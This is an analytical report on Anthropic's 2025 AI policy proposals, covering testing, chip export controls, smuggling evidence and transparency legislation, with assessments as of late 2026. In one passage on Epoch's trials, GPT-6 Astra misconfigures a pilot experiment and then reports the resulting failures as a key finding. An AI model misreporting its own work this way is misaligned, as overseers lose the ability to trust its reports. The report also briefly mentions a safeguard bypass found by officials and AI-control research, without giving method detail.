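# Anthropic's Policy Proposals in 2025: The AI Action Plan, Chip Export Controls, Transparency, Energy and Jobs

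## The forecast of powerful AI and the March 2025 submission to the White House

Anthropic is an American company that develops artificial intelligence and sells access to it, chiefly through an assistant named Claude. In 2025 it published a series of proposals for how governments, above all the US government, should handle advanced AI. The proposals covered how to test it, which chips to keep out of China, what developers should disclose, where the electricity should come from, and how to prepare for the effects on jobs. Anthropic has a commercial stake in most of these questions, so its arguments need the same scrutiny as any other company's.

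The proposals share a few terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model on large amounts of data, and running the trained model for users is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, the processing power that specialized chips supply. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

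The occasion for the first proposal was an executive order of January 23, 2025, in which President Trump called for an AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas, with a deadline of March 15. According to NITRD, the federal computing-research program that helped run the call, the plan was to sustain American dominance in AI and keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. The program lists 10,068 responses. The White House (2025) had invited universities, industry groups, companies and state, local and tribal governments to reply. Anthropic sent ten pages, and followed them with narrower documents over the year:

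- March 6: the submission on the AI Action Plan
- April: a comment on the Diffusion Rule, which limited the AI chips that most countries could buy
- July: a framework for transparency rules covering the largest developers
- July: "Build AI in America", a report on electricity and data centers
- July 23: a reply to the finished Action Plan
- October: a set of possible policy responses to AI's economic effects

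### The definition and the date

In the March submission, Anthropic (2025) described a kind of system that did not yet exist and that it called "powerful AI". Such a system would have four properties:

1. Intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
2. Command of every interface open to a person doing digital work: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet.
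3. The capacity to reason through complex tasks alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a very capable employee would.
4. Control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic stated the date with varying confidence. It wrote in the submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but in its web summary it said it expected the technology in late 2026 or early 2027. Elsewhere in the submission, it wrote without qualification that the technology will arrive during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. The first statement is hard to refute because it claims only that powerful AI could arrive by then. Anthropic cited research trends, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the improvement in its latest products, but gave no calculation deriving a year from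 those trends.

Much of the rest of the submission depends on the forecast date. The target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 makes sense only if the demand arrives around then. Tighter chip controls give the United States a limited lead, which is worth most if the decisive systems appear while it lasts. Government testers need staff and secure computers before dangerous models exist, and agencies hire slowly. Protecting model weights from theft and collecting better labor statistics would be sensible even if powerful AI arrived a decade later than forecast.

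### The four properties in late 2026

By December 2026 the forecast period had begun, and frontier models had gone well beyond those of March 2025.

The forecast of Nobel-level ability across most disciplines has been partly met. Mathematics is the strongest case. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. It scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, credits Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.2, with solving two open problems in theoretical physics.

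AI models have been less successful at inventing new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Models have done better when a benchmark defines success in advance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Nobel-winning work usually includes deciding what to look for,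 which AI models still do less well.

Models meet the definition's requirement for using digital interfaces, as written. They can read a screen, operate a mouse and keyboard and browse the internet. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Using an interface is easier than finishing a job, however. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, put the best success rate at 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

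Anthropic's forecast that AI would work independently for long periods has been partly met. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a company that would need twenty minutes of attention a month. The model screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a sales newsletter, and asked before sending any records requests. This is close to the conduct Anthropic described, but Mollick ended the trial before learning whether the model could run the business.

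Anthropic's standard for this property was a highly capable employee, and Epoch AI has tested models against nearly the same standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's daily work in November. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covered an earlier round and was published in October, found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. GPT-6 Astra ran one pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the systems under study. An employee who did this would need supervision, even if they could work all week without a break. Epoch has already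 handed part of one basic charting task to AI.

The requirement to control physical equipment is also partly met, on a generous reading. Mollick had Fable 5.2 control a small USB keyboard with lights, a knob and a joystick. The model worked out the controls from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games for the keyboard. A laboratory robot is harder to control, because a wrong instruction can ruin a sample or hurt someone. Mollick excluded physical work from his own definition of general intelligence, and even on computer tasks he judged Fable 5.2 "almost" there, with gaps in taste and judgment.

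Anthropic's definition requires a single system to have all four properties, and no model yet has them all fully. The forecast's earliest date was therefore somewhat too early for such a system, but 2027 is still possible.

### What Anthropic asked for in March

The submission contains six groups of recommendations. Anthropic further developed those on chip exports, electricity supply and measuring AI's economic effects in later documents. It covered the other three, on testing, security and federal use of AI, most fully in this submission.

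Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, American or foreign, for uses that bear on national security. To support this, it reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting aspects of biological weapons development. Internal tests showed the improvement, and exercises with the US and UK government AI institutes confirmed it. Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, answered most of the company's questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear.

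The R1 result measures how readily the model helps users. Anthropic conceded that R1 had no direct national-security capability, and it gave neither the number of questions nor other models' scores on them. The result is weak evidence that R1 is dangerous, but a better reason to test downloadable models quickly, since nobody can recall weights once they are public.

To build this capacity, Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and other developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would write the tests with defense and intelligence agencies. The testers would get classified cloud and on-site computing, which they need for tests involving weapons secrets, and staff with both security and technical knowledge. Anthropic argued that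 the law should require developers to test if evidence shows critical risks, but that the government must first be able to gather that evidence. It did not ask for compulsory testing at once. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, pointed out that a testing rule would change little for Anthropic, which had already submitted a model voluntarily. The rule would be a greater burden on a competitor that had not done so.

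Chip controls depend on better laboratory security, because a rival denied the chips to train a frontier model could steal the weights of a finished one. Anthropic proposed channels for sharing threat intelligence between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for company staff, and NIST standards for the buildings and computers that hold models. It also wanted standards for confidential computing, which keeps weights and user data encrypted even while a chip processes them. The government would do most of this work. The proposals put pressure on companies only through procurement. The government could demand stronger security from companies that sell to it, but other developers would not have to change their practices.

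Anthropic's request on federal use of AI was the broadest of the six. It urged the administration to identify every instance in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to each of those workflows. Examples included tax processing, veterans' health care and the backlog of Social Security cases. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would work with Congress to remove obstacles, and the president's budget would provide for substantial AI purchases. The same document named US government agencies among Anthropic's customers, so the company was asking the government to enlarge a market in which it sells. Federal clerical work may well benefit, but Anthropic offered no estimate of costs, savings or error rates, and trying to add AI to every workflow could lead agencies to buy it where a simpler fix would do.

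### OpenAI's submission and the missing accidents

A week later, on March 13, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its own proposals. Both companies presented AI as a contest with China, wanted faster construction of power and data centers, and asked for easier government purchasing. OpenAI complained that security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months in government, compared with one to three in the private sector. Both also saw a use for the AI Safety Institute, which OpenAI suggested turning into a single "front door" to the federal government.

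OpenAI wanted companies to cooperate with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and wanted those that took part to be protected in return from state laws on frontier model security. It counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year. Anthropic did not rule out compulsory testing and did not mention state laws. OpenAI also asked the government to defend the use of copyrighted works in training, which Anthropic did not discuss. OpenAI wanted more countries to have easy access to American chips, while Anthropic wanted tighter limits. On both testing and chips, Anthropic was more willing to accept restrictions, though it does not sell chips and had fewer sales to lose from limits on them.

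A different complaint came from LessWrong, an online forum with a long interest in AI risk. After a bot reposted Anthropic's summary there, a commenter objected that the recommendations were all about misuse and beating China, with nothing on accidents. The commenter wrote that bad things could happen without anyone intending harm, and that addressing them might require changing what companies build as well as testing it afterwards. The commenter drew a comparison with seatbelts and speed limits for cars.

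The full text mostly supports this criticism. The tests it proposes are for capabilities that an adversary could exploit, and its security measures are meant to prevent theft. The closest it comes to the commenter's concern is one line in ten pages, which proposes only that the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence study what might be necessary for "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act on their own. The recommendations on economic disruption do address a harm that requires no malicious actor, so "nothing" is slightly too strong if social upheaval counts. Anthropic may have chosen its emphasis to suit an administration that had asked about dominance, but the submission still contained almost no policy on the loss of control, despite the company's focus on safety.

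### The Action Plan and Anthropic's reply

The administration published the Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The comparison below between the plan and the March submission uses the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents.

| Anthropic's request in March | Action Plan in July |
|---|---|
| Keep the AI Safety Institute and test models for national security risks | Yes, under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in partnership with developers |
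| Classified computing for model tests | Classified computing for agencies in general |
| Specialist staff for evaluations | Recruitment of leading AI researchers to federal agencies |
| Threat intelligence for AI companies | A sharing center for critical infrastructure, plus joint work with developers against hackers and insiders |
| Faster clearances for company staff | Absent |
| Security standards for AI clusters | Standards for high-security data centers |
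| AI in every workflow that handles text, images, audio or video | Frontier language models for all federal employees whose work could benefit |
| Controls on the H20, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market | Absent, though with stronger enforcement of chip controls |
| 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Faster permits, with no numerical target |
| New survey questions on AI and work | Analysis of existing data and a workforce research hub |
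| A common standard of company disclosure | Absent |

The administration also ordered a research program that Anthropic had not proposed, covering interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), AI control and resistance to attack. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed these steps as useful for security. They come closer to addressing the LessWrong commenter's worry than anything in Anthropic's March submission, although the administration's stated aim was reliable military and national-security use.

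In its reply the same day, Anthropic praised the research program, the work of CAISI, the plans for faster permits and the push for federal adoption of AI. It regretted the lack of disclosure requirements and objected to the administration's recent decision to let H20 sales to China resume. It shared the administration's dislike of a patchwork of state AI laws and preferred one national standard, but opposed a ten-year ban on such laws as "too blunt an instrument" while Congress had passed nothing.

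Anthropic also wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its submission. The two do overlap, but this is weak evidence of influence, because more than 10,000 parties had replied and OpenAI had asked for several of the same things. Some of the matches Anthropic claimed are also inexact. It listed among the plan's proposals an instruction to OMB to address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles". The plan contains no such instruction, and the wording is nearly that of Anthropic's own March submission. The tasks the plan does give OMB include helping with a procurement toolbox and convening agencies for pilot projects. Anthropic also claimed overlap with the plan's review of federal regulations that hinder AI, but in March it had asked only about barriers to deployment inside federal agencies, a much narrower matter than rules on the whole industry.

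The administration has carried out its AI Action Plan unevenly. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations and found that by August 27, 2026, seven were complete, 54 were partly carried out, nine were in progress, and 33 could not be verified by outsiders. Testing is among the more advanced areas. CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which is much the kind of work Anthropic had sought after DeepSeek released R1, though the public record does not show how agencies use the findings. NIST has produced an initial draft on threats to AI data centers. Federal agencies can now buy AI through several new purchasing arrangements, but the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from what they had bought.

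## Compute advantage and the case for chip export controls

Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed most sharply over chips. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, which are rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad or require a government license to do so. It made its fullest case in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to the Commerce Department on April 29. The Biden administration had issued this framework, known as the Diffusion Rule, in January as one of its last acts.

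### How the Diffusion Rule worked

Earlier controls had drawn a line around China and a few other countries. Smugglers could get around it by buying chips elsewhere and sending them on, so the new rule covered the whole world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes three tiers of countries:

- Tier 1 held 18 close allies and chip-making countries, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could import freely.
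- Tier 2 held most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Yemen, and faced caps.
- Tier 3 held countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. Officials would refuse license applications for them by default.

The caps were measured in Nvidia H100s, then the standard chip for AI work. Each Tier 2 country could import the processing power of 49,901 H100s through 2027. The cap allowed fewer of the newer, more powerful chips, only about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s by CSIS's conversion. Tier 2 companies that met strict security standards and cut supply ties with China could apply for up to about 320,000 H100s' worth by the end of 2027. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and at least three quarters in Tier 1 countries overall, with no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

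Small orders were exempt from most of these restrictions. A Tier 2 buyer could acquire up to 1,699 H100s without a license after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. These purchases did not count toward the national cap, so thirty buyers ordering the maximum would together import more chips than their country's cap allowed. Anthropic rounded the limit to 1,700 chips and valued an order of that size at about $40 million, or about $23,500 a chip.

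### What Anthropic asked for

In its March submission to the White House, Anthropic made five requests on exports:

- Put the H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale in China under the earlier limits, under export control.
- Require any country with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before it hosts more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The country would align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.
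- Lower the exemption for small orders.
- Give BIS more money for enforcement.
- Restrict exports of "certain model weights", which Anthropic did not specify.

The H20 request rested on the chip's usefulness for training frontier models as well as for serving users. The H20 is worse than the H100 at the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, but it is very good at generating text. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Those attempts require generating a great deal of text, so the H20 can help with this kind of training.

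By the April comment, the administration had imposed a license requirement on the H20. Anthropic repeated its other requests and asked the government to keep the Diffusion Rule in force during any revision and to keep the May 15 compliance date. It argued that a pause would invite stockpiling. There was good precedent for this concern, since Chinese firms had ordered 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, before the administration imposed the license requirement. Anthropic also suggested letting Tier 2 countries with strong data-center security obtain more chips. It did not propose a new figure for the small-order exemption, leaving that choice to an interagency committee.

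### Compute, Chinese chips and the effect of controls

Anthropic's argument begins with scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's performance and its size, training data and compute. If capability follows compute, a country with fewer good chips will have weaker models. Anthropic quoted Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who had called the chip embargo his main constraint and said Chinese labs needed two to four times as much compute as American ones for the same result. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's public summary of its comment, presented this extra compute as a consequence of the chip restrictions. Liang had attributed part of it to less efficient use of data, which chip controls do not cause.

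The argument also requires that China cannot make equivalent chips. Anthropic supported this by comparing two generations of chips from Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Performance is given in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Year | Teraflops | Watts | Teraflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
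| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

Huawei began slightly ahead of Nvidia on performance per watt. Over the next generation Huawei improved by 14% and Nvidia by 167%, which left Huawei's 910C at half the level of Nvidia's GB200. In raw performance the 910C reaches less than a third of the GB200. A buyer with enough electricity can make up for this by wiring together more chips, and Anthropic conceded that Huawei's complete systems could match or exceed Nvidia's. China has plenty of cheap power, so the harder limit is how many chips it can make. According to Anthropic's comment, only about 20% of Huawei's 910B chips were free of defects. Chinese factories also cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

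As evidence that export controls were slowing China, Anthropic cited Epoch AI's estimates that US labs had increased their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese labs threefold. If both had started with equal compute, after three years US compute would have grown 125-fold (5³) and Chinese compute 27-fold (3³), leaving US labs with about 4.6 times as much. Chinese labs would then need roughly another 17 months to match that US level.

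Chinese models have so far trailed by less than that, despite the large American advantage in compute. In *2028*, a May 2026 paper on US–China competition, Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. It attributed the small gap to Chinese talent, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

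Epoch's figures are weaker evidence that the controls caused the difference in growth. The slowdown dates from late 2021, but the United States first controlled these AI chips in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chip controls therefore cannot have started the slowdown, though they may have prolonged it. Restrictions from Trump's first term, which also covered chipmaking equipment, might have contributed earlier.

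Anthropic also predicted that by 2027 countries using older chips could face training costs ten times as high. It cited a doubling of chip performance every two years, and at that rate a tenfold gap takes more than six and a half years to develop. The prediction fits a country limited to chips from about 2020, such as the A100. For a country cut off from new chips in 2025, the same rate implies only a doubling of costs by 2027.

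### The smuggling evidence

Anthropic treated smuggling as the main way around the export controls, but some of its examples do not support this. In one, an operation sent 53,000 banned American chips to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. Anthropic valued the chips at $12 million, or about $226 each. The same number of H100s would have cost around $1.25 billion. Chips this cheap were almost certainly not the kind used to train frontier models.

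Anthropic also mentioned smugglers who hid processors in a prosthetic baby bump and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. The first case, as reported in the news, involved a woman carrying just over 200 Intel Alder Lake desktop processors. The lobster shipment did contain Nvidia graphics chips, but neither case is evidence of smuggling on a scale that matters to an AI lab.

A case in Singapore is much stronger evidence. By Anthropic's account, prosecutors there alleged that local firms had arranged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. At the H100 price above, that sum would buy at most 16,600 chips, a third of the Diffusion Rule's cap for a Tier 2 country. Anthropic also cited a news report that several smuggling operations regularly made deals worth more than $100 million.

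In December 2025 Nvidia said it did not see widespread smuggling, as Stocktwits' *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* (2025) reported. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the Chinese military would avoid relying on American chips for security reasons. Even if Huang was right, commercial labs such as DeepSeek would still have reason to buy American chips.

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling servers. Anthropic put the servers' value at $2.5 billion, more than six times the value in the Singapore case. Two senators then asked the commerce secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks on smuggling had misled the officials who licensed Nvidia's sales, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

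Huang changed position on December 3, 2026, in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he admitted he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, and that he described a complicated supply chain in which other companies assemble the computers. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia itself had complied with export controls. The testimony supports Anthropic's claim that smuggling takes place, but does not establish its scale.

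Remote access may be a larger gap in the controls than smuggling. Until late 2026, US law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not import. The 2026 Anthropic paper cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Agreements with host governments could have addressed these rentals, which better customs enforcement would not have affected. In April 2025, Anthropic had added remote access to the terms it wanted in such agreements.

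### Data centers abroad and the reaction of other countries

Anthropic's last argument for the Diffusion Rule concerned American allies and partners more than China. The company predicted that, without limits, companies would build data centers wherever they found cheap power and subsidies, and that the United States could depend on data centers abroad within three to five years. It compared this risk with what happened to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which American firms first developed and Chinese firms now dominate.

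The comparison is loose because Chinese manufacturers took over the production of solar panels, whereas many of the foreign data centers would have belonged to American companies using American chips. The shift abroad also had not gone far. According to the industry data CSIS used, the United States already had over half of the world's AI data-center capacity, and Tier 1 countries had more than three quarters. The 7% ceiling would have mattered more, because it threatened specific projects such as Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia. Chips were also scarce, as Anthropic noted, so limits on foreign buyers would have left more for American labs, including Anthropic.

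CSIS thought the rule could weaken American influence over the countries it capped. Tier 2 governments would resent a policy designed to keep them a generation behind, and might together build a less advanced but independent supply of AI. CSIS expected them to drift away from the United States gradually. The rule also imposed export controls on the weights of advanced models trained on American-controlled hardware, unless the developer published them. This gave Tier 2 developers a reason to favor open models, which China released more of than any other country.

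Other countries had few alternatives in the short run, since CSIS itself judged Huawei one to two generations behind and unable to replace Nvidia soon. Anthropic's proposal to give secure countries more chips would have eased some of the resentment. In 2026 Anthropic added that China can export its own chips only if American chips help meet Chinese demand, so selling to China could strengthen Huawei abroad. That is plausible as long as Chinese factories produce too few chips for both markets. Anthropic had a weaker answer on open models. It observed that businesses adopt Chinese open models less than the leading closed ones, and that Chinese labs had begun to keep their best work private.

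### From the H20 to the H200

The administration restricted H20 sales in April 2025, as Anthropic had requested, but had reversed that decision by late July, when Anthropic objected to the resumption of sales. It also abandoned the Diffusion Rule. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025) dates this to May, when companies were due to begin complying with the rule.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced AI chip. The Justice Department announced a crackdown on a ring smuggling H200s to China the same day, according to *Democratic Senator calls on Nvidia CEO to testify on Trump’s greenlight* (Alper, 2025). BIS began reviewing H200 applications case by case in January 2026. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan, which let the government collect a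 25% tariff.

*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive said that shipments had stopped, but gave no reason. According to AsiaOne, Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. By late 2026, the Chinese government was limiting the legal flow of chips at least as much as the US government was.

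### Effects on China's chip industry

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a careful version of the objection that controls spur China to build its own chips. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to the May 2026 paper, he argued that the case for controls depends on the timeline. If AI transforms national power within two years, slowing China now is very valuable. If AI takes a decade or more to spread through militaries and economies, as electricity did, China has time to develop its own chip supply, and the controls may speed that up. Ding pointed out that Amodei had forecast transformative AI for 2026 or 2027, and that the new paper put it in 2028.

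Rapid progress in 2026 makes it harder to argue that the capabilities are far away. But Ding's historical evidence is mostly about how long organizations take to use a technology after it exists, and better models do not necessarily shorten that time. Ding also said that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on AI safety, whereas Anthropic argued that a large American lead would improve the prospects for such cooperation.

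Anthropic also replied to the point about Chinese industry. It argued that Beijing had launched its main chip programs years before the controls and, despite heavy spending, had made little progress on the most difficult steps, including the mass production of high-bandwidth memory. An analysis Anthropic cited used company roadmaps to project that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output would still grow under this projection if Nvidia's more than doubled in 2027.

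More recently, when the United States offered China the H200, a good chip, the Chinese government held most of the supply at the border, even though Chinese companies were short of compute. Looser controls would therefore probably not end China's drive for self-sufficiency. Still, four years of controls may have helped convince the Chinese government that it could not rely on American suppliers, and if so, the United States has already suffered the harm that Ding describes.

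### Anthropic's position in 2026 and the controls on its own models

In the May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the remaining gaps. It wanted more money for enforcement, an end to Chinese labs' use of controlled chips in foreign data centers, tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation. It proposed no country caps. In 2025 Anthropic had praised caps on foreign compute for keeping construction in the United States, but it now urged the administration to promote American AI hardware and models around the world.

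On November 15, 2026, BIS (2026) released an interim rule on foreign data centers to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies that report their activities, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). All five countries had been in Tier 2 of the Diffusion Rule. Like that rule, the new one restricts chip exports to third countries, but only to a handful instead of most of the world.

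Anthropic had meanwhile become subject to export controls itself. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it by letter to obtain a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The department lifted the order on June 30, after the company added safeguards.

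Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it described the bypass as narrow and no more useful than what other public models could already do. Anthropic is an interested party, though the department's quick reversal suggests that the problem was fixable. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law to set out a transparent and fair process for doing so. Its March 2025 request for limits on "certain model weights" had not mentioned such a process.

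## Transparency rules for the largest developers

Anthropic's main proposal in 2025 for companies that build AI models was a duty to disclose. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published on July 7, 2025, called for a law requiring the largest developers to publish how they test for severe risks and what they do about them. Each company would choose its own practices, and the law would not set a level of safety that models had to reach.

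The proposal followed a dispute in Congress over state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed this moratorium in a *New York Times* article in June. He argued that it would prevent states from acting while the federal government had no plan, and that Congress should pass a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, six days before Anthropic published its framework.

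### What the July framework required

Anthropic proposed identifying frontier developers by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. It did not set final thresholds, but gave examples it had discussed internally, such as about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research and development or capital. Smaller companies would be exempt.

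The central document would be a Secure Development Framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. A two-page legal outline, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, limits these risks to two kinds. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other is significant harm from models that act on their own against the intentions of their developers and users. Cyberattacks by people using a model were not on the list. A covered developer would have to:

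- write a framework that names the models it applies to, the planned tests and safeguards, the officer responsible, the process for changing it, and the channels through which employees can raise concerns
- follow the framework, and confirm before releasing a frontier model that it has done so
- publish the framework on its website and certify publicly that it complies
- publish a system card, which summarizes a model's tests, results and safeguards, with each new model or substantial new capability

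Developers could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and details that would endanger the public or the model's security, as long as they noted and justified each omission.

The proposed law would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and the attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations. A company would have 30 days to correct a violation. The outline doesn't set the size of the penalties or assign an agency to check the certificates. Anthropic expected employees to do much of the checking, because once lying about compliance is illegal, existing whistleblower laws protect someone who reports the lie. Companies would also have to follow their frameworks, so a company that ignored its own plan would break the law even if it never lied about it.

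### Four texts compared

Three other texts address much the same issues as Anthropic's July proposal. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the Advanced AI Framework, a successor to its July proposal. Three of the four texts measure models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them (FLOP).

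| | July 2025 framework | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53 | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Frontier developers with $100 million revenue, or $1 billion R&D or capital spending (examples) | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with full duties only above $500 million revenue | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI R&D |
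| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a plan; system cards | State-of-the-art plan; judge risks acceptable before release | Publish and follow a plan; model reports; incident reports | As SB 53, plus a public risk report every six months |
| **Outside checks** | None | External evaluators, with two exceptions; AI Office | None required, but use of evaluators disclosed | At least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review |
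| **Penalties** | Civil penalties, no amount | Under the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Rising with global revenue and repeat violations |

The thresholds matter most for a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. Anthropic's July examples would cover a developer with $60 million in revenue, $1.2 billion in R&D spending and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, if legislators treated the revenue and R&D thresholds as alternatives. The June 2026 framework would also cover it because of its R&D spending, provided that at least $1 billion of that went on AI. The EU AI Act has no revenue test, so its duties would apply if the developer sold the model in Europe, and the Code would apply if the developer signed it.

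California would regulate the same company much more lightly, as a frontier developer but not a large one. The company would have to publish basic facts about each model, report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. It would not need a safety plan or face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. Revenue is a poor measure of danger here, since this company could train a model as capable as those of far richer competitors.

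### The EU Code and its enforcement

The Code mainly requires disclosure to regulators. Signatories must give the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises advanced models, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of adopting it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers should also publish summaries when needed to reduce risks.

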